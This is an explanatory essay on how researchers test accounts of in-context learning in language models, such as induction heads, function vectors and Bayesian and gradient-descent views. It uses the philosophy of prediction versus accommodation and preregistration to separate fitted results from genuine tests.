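# Advance prediction and after-the-fact explanation in research on how in-context learning works

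## In-context learning, its proposed mechanisms, and what counts as a prediction

In-context learning is an improvement or change in a language model's behaviour that comes from material in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described the ability at length in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and researchers have since proposed several accounts of how it works. They often write that an account "predicts" a result. Some use the word for a curve fitted to data they already had, and others for a number they wrote down before running an experiment. Readers have to distinguish these uses to judge how far to trust an account.

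Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) illustrate in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* with a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish" as the next word. The prompt doesn't state that the task is nationality, and "Marie Curie was" on its own could just as well continue with "born" or "a physicist". The first two lines are examples, or "shots". A few-shot prompt contains several of these, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, and left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training.

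### Two measures

The first measure is accuracy on a task. Researchers put a fixed number of solved examples in the prompt, add one unsolved query, and count how often the model answers correctly. For instance, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used ten examples per prompt and 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks.

The second measure does not require a task. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so less probable tokens have higher loss. Loss tends to fall over the course of a text, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that it falls roughly as a power law in the token's position. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) summarized this drop in one number by comparing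 the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. They chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily" and report that other choices do not change their conclusions. Yin and Steinhardt call the number the token-loss difference, which is a better name because it does not imply that anything like a task is involved.

A model's loss can fall over a long text even if the model can't learn a task from examples. By the 500th token of a novel, the main characters' names have come up several times, and a model that repeats them will lower its loss whether or not it can produce antonyms from ten examples. The curve of loss against token position also depends on the material. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports the power law for language and for video frames but not for the pixels of an image, where loss is highest at the first pixels and near the centre.

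The token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy also change differently with model size. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the token-loss difference settled at about 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) across many sizes, whereas Brown and colleagues saw few-shot accuracy climb steeply with size. Olsson and colleagues point out that this contrast is a little unfair, because the same 0.4 nats is harder to gain from a better starting point. Yin and Steinhardt provide more direct evidence that the measures differ. They disabled two kinds of internal component in 12 models. Disabling one kind mainly hurt few-shot accuracy. Disabling the other affected the token-loss difference more, at least in models above 345 million weights, though the gap narrowed as models grew. A claim about "in-context learning" is therefore hard to test unless it specifies the measure.

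### Four accounts

All four accounts concern the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and two of them refer to particular parts of it. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Activations are the values the model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

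An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. For example, if a text contains A B and later A again, the induction head raises the probability that B comes next. This takes two layers. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" stores at each position information about the token before it, so the position of B records that A preceded it. In the later layer, the induction head at the second A matches A against this stored information and attends to B. One layer is not enough because a head computes its match only from the two positions it compares, and without the earlier layer the position of B has no information about what came before it. Literal copying would fail on the Curie prompt, where the last token is "was" and the tokens that followed "was" earlier are "German" and "Indian". Olsson and colleagues therefore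 propose a looser version, in which heads match similar tokens and promote something similar to what came next. They hypothesize that such heads perform most in-context learning in large models, but rate the evidence as strong for small attention-only models and mostly correlational for large ones.

The literature defines induction heads in two ways, as the post *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out. One definition is the two-head circuit just described, which researchers worked out in two-layer models. The other is behavioural and counts any head that, on a sequence of random tokens repeated once, attends to the right place and promotes the right token. A head deep in a large model can pass the behavioural test even if nobody knows how it works or what it does on ordinary text.

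A *function vector* is a direction in a model's activations, extracted from prompts with examples, that makes the model do the task when added to a prompt without them. On this account, a few heads carry a compact representation of the task, and later layers execute it. To find these heads, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, where the examples no longer reveal the task, replaced one head's output with its average from the correctly labelled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head, averaged the effects over tasks, and kept the heads with the largest effect, 10 of the 448 in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J. The function vector for a task is the sum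 of those heads' average outputs. Adding it to zero-shot prompts, about a third of the way up the network, raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model gets right with ten examples, so 57.5% is the share of its few-shot ability that the vector restores.

Other researchers build the vector differently. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, averages the residual stream at the last token over inputs with correct examples, subtracts the average over inputs without examples, and adds this mean difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, to a new prompt. In the Curie case, that would mean adding a "nationality" vector to "Marie Curie was", with no examples, and looking for "Polish". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes function vectors from "task vectors",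 which researchers take from the whole residual stream without selecting heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their activity departs from its average, without using shuffled prompts. The method may affect the result. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors and task vectors pick up similar representations, but that function vectors did not induce tasks on zero-shot prompts in Google's Gemma 3 models.

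*Implicit Bayesian inference* is an account of a different type. Xie and colleagues suppose that training text comes from many latent concepts, such as the style of a short biography, and that a model which predicts such text well must infer which concept it is reading. The model starts with a prior, the probability of each concept before the prompt. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the prompt if that concept were the right one:

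p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | concept) × p(concept)

Its prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by these posterior probabilities. In an invented example for the Curie prompt, the prior odds are 1 to 4 for "name, then nationality" against "name, then occupation", and each example line is four times as probable under nationality. The odds are even after the Einstein line and 4 to 1 after the Gandhi line, so nationality gets 80% of the weight when the model completes the third line. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) considers a variant in which the model settles on the single most probable concept instead of averaging. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, add that examples act through the likelihood, while directly changing the model's activations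 acts like changing the prior.

The Bayesian account describes a computation and may not specify which components carry it out. Xie and colleagues found in-context learning on their synthetic data in both transformers and LSTMs, an older design without a transformer's attention heads. So the account could be right about a model whether or not induction heads carry out the computation.

The fourth account is that the model carries out *gradient descent in the forward pass*, the single run from prompt to output. Gradient descent is the usual training method, which measures the error on some examples and shifts the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. The claim is that an attention layer can compute the prediction a small model would give after such a step, without changing any of its own weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and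 colleagues, 2022) works this out for linear regression. Suppose the examples pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the query is 3. If a model y = wx starts at w = 0 and takes one step of size 0.2, its new weight is w = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, and it predicts 6. An attention head can reach 6 without computing w. It multiplies each example's input by the query (1×3 and 2×3), uses the products to weight the examples' outputs (2 and 4), and scales the sum, 30, by 0.2.

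The equivalence is exact for linear attention, which omits a normalising step that standard transformers have. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for regression data of this kind, the best possible one-layer model with linear attention implements one step of gradient descent. The proof also shows that training moves the layer towards the Bayes-optimal linear predictor, so the gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts can both be true of the same small model. It is unclear how far these results carry over to language. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) extended the claim to pretrained GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, but von Oswald and colleagues expected their own findings "to only explain a limited part of a complex process".

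### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers test accounts like these by interfering with a model while it runs. In *ablation*, they remove or neutralise a component and measure what changes. Setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, so Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over their task data.

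*Activation patching* replaces an internal activation with one from another run to see whether the output changes accordingly. Todd and colleagues used it to search for attention heads, patching an average activation from many runs with correct labels into a run with shuffled labels.

*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations, at a strength the experimenter chooses, to push its behaviour a particular way. One example is adding a function vector while the model processes a zero-shot prompt.

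### Four senses of "predicts"

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes recent calls for falsifiable, reproducible claims. Whether a result could have falsified a claim depends on what the researchers knew when they made it, and the word "predicts" doesn't show what they knew. In an invented example, a team claims that head 3 in layer 14 of a model causes label copying, which means answering a query with a label that already appears in the prompt.

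The team arrived at the claim by ablating each head in turn on 400 prompts. Ablating this one lowered the rate of copied labels the most, from 70% to 40%. If the paper then states that the account predicts a 30-point drop on those prompts, the drop is a *fitted result*. The team used the drop to choose the account, so the drop could hardly have contradicted it.

Suppose the team had set aside another 100 prompts and found a drop from 68% to 43% on them. This is a *held-out test*, a comparison with data not used in the fitting. It could have shown that the head's apparent effect was a fluke of the first 400 prompts. It is weaker evidence for label copying itself, because the team may have settled on that idea after weeks of looking at similar prompts.

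Later, the paper has a sentence of the form "our hypothesis predicts that the effect will survive nonsense labels", and then reports a drop of 28 points with the labels "foo" and "bar". This is an *undated prediction*, because readers can't tell from the paper when it was made. Someone on the team may have stated it before the experiment, or the team may have tried five variants and written up the one that worked.

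To make a *dated prediction*, the team must record the consequence and its pass criterion before collecting the data, and others must be able to verify that order. For example, the team could deposit a document in a public registry on 1 March and collect the data in April. The document would name a model from another developer, give the rule for picking the head, and state that the claim fails unless ablating the head on 200 new prompts lowers copying by at least 15 points.

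Published work has counterparts to most of these. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 26 tasks and measured the effect of ablating them on 19 others, which is a held-out test. Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that even a one-layer model could form induction heads, and wrote that their hypothesis "predicts" a jump in in-context learning there. The jump appeared, but they do not say when they made the prediction. Nadaf lists an expected steering accuracy for each of 12 tasks and describes the list as pre-registered and formulated before any experiment. The reliability of that claim depends on the record behind it, though the misses Nadaf reports add some credibility. For example, he expected an accuracy of at most 0.05 for capitalising a word, and measured 0.41 to 0.87 on the Llama and Gemma models.

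One result can carry more than one of these labels, because whether the data were used to build the account is separate from whether anyone dated the statement. Bigelow and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between their fitted Bayesian model and a language model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. This is a held-out test whether or not anyone dated the statement. The invented April experiment is both held-out and dated.

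A result's label can also depend on which account is being assessed. After the capitalisation results contradicted his expectation, Nadaf suggested that networks of this size may treat letter operations as pattern matching rather than as the step-by-step procedures he had assumed. If his list does predate the experiments, the same accuracies are a failed dated prediction for the old assumption and a fitted result for the new one.

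## Why it matters whether the result was known first

Nadaf offered his pattern-matching explanation only after seeing the capitalisation results. Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1840s about whether results support an explanation more strongly if it was proposed before they were known. In their terms, a hypothesis *accommodates* a result if someone designed it to fit that result, and *predicts* the result if it fits without having been designed to. *Predictivism* is the view that predicted results are better evidence than accommodated ones.

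William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens, Popper and Kuhn on Whewell's side and Keynes on Mill's.

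### The case that timing is irrelevant

If support is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a result, it doesn't depend on which came first. Suppose an account implies that ablating a certain head will lower label copying by 20 to 40 points, and the measured drop is 30. That result agrees with the account whether the researchers wrote the account down before or after the experiment, and a drop of 5 points would have contradicted it in either case.

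Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that facts used to construct a hypothesis can't support it, because they "had no chance of refuting" it. Colin Howson replied that the experiment could have come out differently, in which case that same hypothesis would have been false. He gave the example of an urn with an unknown share of black tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, finds that 30% are black, and proposes that about 30% of the urn's tickets are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though they were used to construct it.

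Keynes thought predictions look like better evidence than they are because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason adds to the support. If the hypothesis was only a guess, he thought, proposing it first adds no support.

The history of physics also counts against judging evidence only by whether it was known before the theory. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory well before Einstein proposed general relativity, and physicists still took the orbit as strong support for his theory. Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, notes that most philosophers have therefore stopped defining prediction by date. They ask instead whether the theorist used the data to construct the theory, and by the usual account Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to construct his.

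Some statisticians hold the *likelihood principle*, which says that data bear on a hypothesis only through how probable the hypothesis and its rivals made those data. On this view, the same data provide the same evidence whether a team planned to use 200 prompts or kept adding prompts until the result looked good. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, objects that the second team is more likely to announce an effect that doesn't exist, and that anyone judging its evidence should take this into account. The two sides disagree about what evidence is, and preregistration has a much clearer purpose on Mayo's view.

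### What a researcher can do with the answer in hand

The best reply to Keynes is *weak predictivism*, a view that shares much with his. On this view, predicting a result does not in itself support a theory more than explaining it afterward, but a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or a theory without contrived parts. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, describes views of this kind as widely accepted.

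Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that knowing the result first matters because it allows overfitting. Measurements contain noise, so a good theory will rarely fit them perfectly. A researcher who already has the data can keep adjusting a theory until it fits the noise too, and it will then do worse on new data. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie forms hers after seeing all of it. Penny can't have fitted noise she hadn't seen, and her success is also evidence that she didn't overfit the part she had.

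This advantage disappears if readers can check for overfitting directly. One way is the Akaike criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log p(data | best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

In an invented example, each account's score is its log-probability minus its number of adjustable parameters. One account has 3 parameters and a log-probability of −120, so it scores −123. A rival with 12 parameters fits better, at −114, but scores −126, so the first account is expected to predict better despite its worse fit. Hitchcock and Sober argue that once readers can compute such scores, it no longer matters which account predicted the result and which was fitted to it afterward.

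Readers of interpretability papers can seldom count an explanation's adjustable parameters, because most mechanistic explanations are in words. Olsson and colleagues' looser version of induction heads, for example, matches "similar" tokens, and nobody can say how many parameters "similar" adds. Papers may also leave out the layers and prompt sets that the team tried and dropped. A dated prediction partly makes up for this missing information.

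Peter Lipton made a related argument about *fudging*. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Researchers who already know an awkward result can add such an assumption and sincerely think it natural. Similarly, a team that finds an attention head copying every label except numerals might decide that the head handles "verbal" labels. If the team had made its prediction before seeing the result, it would not have known which exception to add.

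In Maher's thought experiment, one person correctly predicts 99 coin flips, another watches the same flips and reports them, and both then predict that the hundredth will be heads. Most people trust the first person far more, since 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. Marc Lange changed one detail and had the coin alternate strictly between tails and heads. In that case, the person who only watched seems about as trustworthy as the one who predicted the flips. Lange argues that an irregular sequence is probably an arbitrary list, whose first 99 items are no evidence about the next, while an alternating sequence has an obvious pattern.

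Dellsén points out that explaining existing data also has an advantage, because data that existed before a hypothesis are less likely to have been faked or manipulated to fit it. He presents this as a complement to weak predictivism, and the two are easy to combine. An account of in-context learning gains one kind of support from matching measurements that an unconnected group published earlier, and another from a forecast that its proponents could have got wrong.

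### Data that a theory needed

In 1974, Alan Musgrave raised a puzzle about judging a theory's support by whether the theorist used the data to build it. Two scientists independently propose the same theory, one working from data sets P and Q and the other from P alone. Q then seems to support the theory for the second scientist but not for the first.

John Worrall asks whether anyone needed the data to build the theory. The core of a theory often leaves some quantities open. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes support the claim that sodium light has this wavelength only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a different experiment,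 that result supports the wave theory without any such condition. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the theory or the result came first. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that even Maher's account identifies no scientifically significant way in which the order matters.

Steering strength is an open quantity of this kind. Suppose a team adds a "nationality" vector to 100 prompts at ten strengths and gets its best accuracy, 60%, at strength 4. By Worrall's reasoning, this result supports the choice of strength 4 if there is already reason to believe in the vector. Accuracy on a new set of names at strength 4 would support the vector itself, even if a colleague had measured it earlier and nobody had read the result.

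Olsson and colleagues' prediction about altered one-layer models has no date, but on Worrall's view this matters less than it would for a tuned steering strength. The alteration lets those models form induction heads, so the jump in in-context learning follows from the core of the researchers' account, and nobody needed the result to set a parameter.

However, a tuned result can support the core of an account too. Suppose the team had also tried ten strengths with each of 50 random vectors, and no vector got above 6% at any strength. Then tuning the strength could hardly explain the 60% result.

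### Severity, and what a registration adds

Deborah Mayo's *severe test* covers the random-vector case. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it if it were false. Mayo developed the idea around 1990, after noticing that researchers can use the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it severely. For example, a teacher adds up a class's exam scores and concludes that the average is 61. The conclusion comes entirely from the scores, but it could not have matched them if it were false.

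When police search a DNA database without a suspect in mind, they form their hypothesis only after the search finds a match. The match can still be strong evidence against that person. If the chance of a false match is one in a billion for each person and the database holds a million people, the chance of any false match is only about 0.1%.

Mayo contrasts such cases with a study that the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1959. Its investigators compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs, some would probably have been highly correlated by chance even if no experience had affected any trait. Like the police, the investigators searched the data, but their method was much more likely to produce a false finding.

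Readers can judge how severely a claim was tested only if they know what else the researchers tried, and what they would have tried if the first result had disappointed them. A published paper can leave both out. Preregistration records the hypotheses, measures, analyses and decision rules before anyone has seen the data, so readers can compare the plan with the paper and object to any changes. Daniel Lakens and colleagues give this as the main justification for preregistration, and Mayo agrees.

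A team can preregister a prediction, an analysis plan, or both. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* explains that registering a prediction shows how the researchers arrived at the hypothesis, while registering an analysis plan shows how they produced the evidence. If a team registered the prediction that ablating head 3 will lower label copying, but not how it would measure copying, it could still choose the measure that best supports its prediction after seeing the data.

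A prediction registered in advance can still be a weak test. If ablating almost any head in a layer lowers copying a little, a prediction that copying will fall would come true even if the explanation behind it were false.

### The arithmetic of many analyses

Suppose a head has no effect on label copying, and a researcher runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of finding an effect by accident. The chance that all 20 correctly find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false success is the remainder:

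1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Two layers, five steering strengths and two prompt templates give an interpretability researcher 20 possible analyses, and adding a choice of three sets of heads and two metrics raises the number to 120. Even a researcher who runs only one analysis has made a choice that depended on the data if they looked at the data first and picked the template that seemed cleanest.

The 64% is only illustrative, because these analyses are not independent. Neighbouring steering strengths have similar effects, and two metrics computed from the same output probabilities tend to rise and fall together. If the 20 analyses fell into five independent groups, with identical results within each, the chance of a false success would be 23%. If all 20 always agreed, it would be 5%. The risk can still be large when analyses overlap. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*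 cites a simulation by Simmons and colleagues of five choices common in psychology, such as switching between two outcome measures or dropping one of three conditions. Together they raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

Choosing the best of many results also exaggerates its size. If 20 attention heads have no effect, and each is measured with independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the head that looks best will on average show an effect of nearly 4 points.

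A researcher who has kept count of the analyses can correct for their number. Requiring each of the 20 to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5% keeps the overall chance of a false success at or below 5%, however correlated the analyses are. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the layer and strength on some prompts, then run a single test on others that were not used in making that choice.

### Explanations formed after the results

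*Hypothesising after the results are known*, or HARKing, usually means presenting an explanation suggested by the data as if it had come before the data. Choi calls it accommodation disguised as prediction and says the same of *p-hacking*, in which a researcher tries analyses until one is statistically significant and reports only that one. *State of the field* quotes Michael Gardner, who thought that lying about having predicted a result would be "akin to fabricating experimental results". That reaction makes most sense if predictions really do count for more, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain by lying.

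A researcher who reasons the same way openly, as Nadaf does, deceives no one. Readers can see that he got his new idea from the capitalisation results, and they can wait for a test on other letter operations before accepting it.

Research on in-context learning depends on exploration of this kind. Todd and colleagues, for example, could hardly have identified their function-vector heads without first trying every head. Choi describes a rule psychologists have for such work: data that suggested a hypothesis may not be reused to confirm it, and the finding stays provisional until someone checks it on independent data. According to Maziarz, Rubin and Donkin also argue that openly exploratory researchers have less reason to cheat because nobody expects them to confirm anything.

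### Objections to preregistration

Several critics say that preregistration distracts from the larger problem of weak theory. Szollosi and colleagues argue that a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon. A team could register, without any reason, that head 3 will matter more than head 7, and if one of the two must matter more, the forecast would have an even chance of coming true. Registration can't fix a weak theory, but it can expose the weakness early, because a team that tries to write down which result would count against its account may find that it can't name one.

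Registering predictions need not restrict exploratory work. A plan written too early could tie researchers to the wrong layer or stop them from following up something odd, but a team can search freely, keep a log of what it tried, and register only the final test. The extra work is then writing the plan and running one more experiment. That may take little time for ablations on an open model and considerable time if the test means training new models.

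How well registration works in practice is less clear. Choi reports that researchers often depart from their registered plans and that, by one estimate, close to half of the registrations on one large repository remain unpublished. A prominent study that credited preregistration and similar methods with highly replicable findings was retracted after critics showed, among other things, that its authors had not preregistered that claim. Rubin (2025) discusses two cases in which registration does not help others judge severity. According to Maziarz, Rubin thinks registration helps only if researchers may not deviate from the plan. Lakens disagrees, because a deviation can correct a mistake in the plan and make the conclusion more valid.

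The evidence is better for *Registered Reports*, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the researchers collect any data. These reports contain positive results less often than ordinary papers do. Choi cites a calculation by Scheel and colleagues that the format could have no effect on bias only if more than 90% of the hypotheses in ordinary papers were correct and their experiments detected more than 90% of real effects, both of which are implausible.

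Maziarz objects that even perfect plans leave researchers free to choose which experiment to register. If results change with small details of design, and journals reward novelty, then teams can register whichever variant is likely to contradict earlier work. He is writing about crowded fields such as psychology, but researchers studying in-context learning have the same freedom when they choose prompt templates and steering strengths. Registration makes a single test easier to judge, but it can't show that the result would hold with a different template.

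### When to believe a post-hoc explanation

An explanation proposed after the result was known can still deserve belief, especially if whoever proposed it had few free choices. People had watched planets appear to reverse direction long before Copernicus. In his system, the reversals follow from the claim that the earth and the planets circle the sun, because the earth periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the centre, needed extra circles adjusted to fit. Both explanations came after the observations, but Copernicus had much less room to adjust his to fit them. Readers of an explanation of in-context learning can ask whether the result would also follow with a neighbouring layer, another template or a different metric, or only with the combination in the paper.

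Independent lines of evidence help because the same accident is unlikely to produce all of them. Todd and colleagues raised accuracy on prompts without examples by adding function vectors, and Yin and Steinhardt lowered few-shot accuracy by disabling the kind of attention heads that carry those vectors. A lucky choice of steering strength might explain the first result but not the second. Running the same steering experiment on ten templates would give much weaker support, since a flaw in the experiment could affect all ten.

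The explanation should also fit the result much better than any alternative. A dent in her 1976 Camaro first convinced Mayo that the data used to build a hypothesis can also test it well. She looked for a car whose tail fin matched the dent and inferred that this type of car had caused it. Although she built the hypothesis to fit the dent, the dent was a good test because hardly anything else could have left that shape. A drop in label copying rarely points so clearly to one cause. Ablating head 3 might lower copying because the head copies labels, or because it detects where an answer should begin and removing it disrupts the model's output. Predicting the drop in advance would not help the team choose between these explanations, since both imply it. The team needs prompts for which the two explanations imply different results, such as ones where the answer's position is obvious but its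 label has not appeared before.

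## Reading a paper: telling a fitted result from a tested one

Authors seldom say which results they fitted and which they tested. Readers can usually work it out, but the details are often in places that are easy to skip, such as an appendix on model fitting or the author contributions statement. It helps to go through a paper in a fixed order.

1. List every sentence in which the authors claim that their account predicts something. Searching for "predict" is not enough, because in papers on language models most of the hits will be about the next token. Authors also write that a result is "expected", or that it is what they would see if the account were true.

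2. For each of these sentences, find out what the authors already knew. The related-work section, the same group's earlier papers and any description of how the project began are good places to look. Check whether they used any result they already knew to build the account.

3. Count the free parameters and the choices of data. If there is an equation, count the numbers it leaves open and how often the authors refitted them. The choices of data include the datasets, layers, prompt templates and steering strengths, and any models the authors tried and left out. Comparing the number of settings they ran with the number they analysed can turn up an exclusion.

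4. Write down a result that would have counted as failure. If the sentence contains "may" or "perhaps", there might not be one. Ask also what a rival account would have led the authors to expect, since a result that both accounts imply can't favour either.

5. Look for a dated record, such as a registration, a time-stamped repository, or an earlier version of the paper that contains the prediction but not the experiment. The record must also give the pass criterion.

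6. Give each result one or more of the four labels: fitted result, held-out test, undated prediction or dated prediction. An argument that reports no new result gets no label. If it is unclear whether the authors used a result to build their account, the weaker label is safer.

### Six arguments for induction heads

The 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues is a good first case because it contains several kinds of evidence, which they graded themselves. It is no longer the latest evidence, since Yin and Steinhardt, among others, have ablated induction heads in larger models than they did.

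Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with between 1 and 40 layers, saving snapshots of each during training. Early on, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed neither change.

The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations. They removed each head in turn at many snapshots of the same model, so these amount to fewer than 50,000 separate tests. A six-layer model with 12 heads per layer and 200 snapshots needs 14,400 ablations on its own. They trained each model only once, and all models trained on the same dataset read the same text in the same order.

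Olsson and colleagues present six arguments that induction heads produce most in-context learning:

| Argument | What they report | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timing | Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning appear in the same window of training | Fitted result for the model that suggested it, undated prediction for the others |
| 2. Changed architecture | A change that makes induction heads easier to form produces the jump in one-layer models | Undated prediction |
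| 3. Ablation | Removing induction heads from small models lowers in-context learning | Undated prediction |
| 4. Examples | Some induction heads in a large model also translate or match abstract patterns | Fitted result |
| 5. Mechanism | The way induction heads work implies that they should lower loss later in a text | None (a deduction) |
| 6. Extrapolation | Small and large models look alike on the team's measurements, so the mechanism is probably the same | None (an analogy) |

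The argument from timing began with an observation in a two-layer model. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Olah first found the change as a bump in the model's training curve, had the idea of checking which tokens' loss had changed most over the bump, and made the connection to in-context learning. The shared timing in that model is therefore a fitted result. Agreement from other models is stronger evidence, because their induction heads could have formed well before or after the jump. However, there is no record that anyone stated the expectation before looking. The statement of contributions also mentions "many iterations of experiments that didn't make it into the final paper", but doesn't give their number.

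The timing is also much coarser for the large models. The team saved each small model 200 times at regular intervals, but each large one only 14 or 15 times, mostly at intervals that doubled. For four of the six large models, consecutive snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the window. If induction heads had formed at 2.6 billion tokens and in-context learning had improved at 4.2 billion, both changes would have first appeared in the same snapshot.

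Olsson and colleagues consider ablation their strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. However, when they ablated a head, they kept its influence on where later heads attend and removed only its contribution to what those heads output. A previous-token head works mainly by influencing where the induction head attends, so this method would make it look unimportant even though the circuit depends on it.

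The ablations also showed, unexpectedly, that removing most of the other heads *raised* the in-context learning score. The team's explanation is that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from earlier text, so damaging the first method leaves more for the second to do. This may well be right, but the team formed the explanation to account for the rise, so the rise is a fitted result for it. The explanation also implies that the gain should come mostly from tokens that earlier text makes predictable, which others could check.

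The examples come from a model with 1,600 heads, 40 in each of its 40 layers. The team picked three that pass the behavioural test for induction heads. One repeats earlier text, and another helps translate between English, French and German. The third works on lines made from simple templates, such as a month followed by an animal, and puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These cases show that such heads exist, but they can't show how much in-context learning depends on them, because the team went looking for heads that did something interesting.

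The argument from mechanism is that an induction head copies what followed earlier occurrences of a token, and a longer text gives it more occurrences to copy from, so loss should fall with position. This is a convincing case that induction heads contribute something, but it doesn't show how much.

A comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper comes closer to testing the mechanism. Adam Scherlis and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced heads' attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating each head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. They don't report the order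 in which they tried these rules, but if they added the two-token rule because 65% seemed low, the extra 10% is a fitted result.

The team describe a rival explanation that the argument from extrapolation does not rule out. Larger models have more heads, and other kinds of heads that work together across layers might form in the same training window as induction heads. Above some model size, those other heads could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

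### The smeared-key experiment

The experiment with a changed architecture is the paper's best test. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and attends most where they match. In the text A B … A, a one-layer model has no previous-token head to record at B's position that A came before B, so nothing in B's key matches the query at the second A.

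Olsson and colleagues added the information directly, by mixing each key with the key of the previous token:

new kⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1. Each head has its own α, learned in training along with the other weights. If σ(α) is 1, the head is ordinary. If σ(α) is 0.1, the key at B's position is 90% A's key, so the query at the second A matches it and the head can copy B. The first token has no predecessor and keeps its own key. The team called these "smeared" keys.

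"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" says that its hypothesis "predicts" the jump in one-layer models with smeared keys. That prediction could easily have failed. Ordinary one-layer models never showed the jump, and smeared keys add only one trainable number per head, or 12 in a one-layer model. The models' design and training were otherwise the same as for the ordinary small ones. If the jump had depended on some other benefit of a second layer, such as extra capacity, the one-layer models with smeared keys should not have shown it.

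The second half of the prediction was much safer. The team wrote that in deeper models the jump "perhaps might happen earlier". This is reasonable, since an induction head with smeared keys doesn't have to wait for a previous-token head to form. But because of the "perhaps", no result could have contradicted the prediction, not even a jump at the usual time in a two-layer model.

The team also considered what they would see if induction heads were only one of several major mechanisms. Part of the improvement might then come early and the rest at the original time. This comparison is useful because the two accounts lead to different expected curves.

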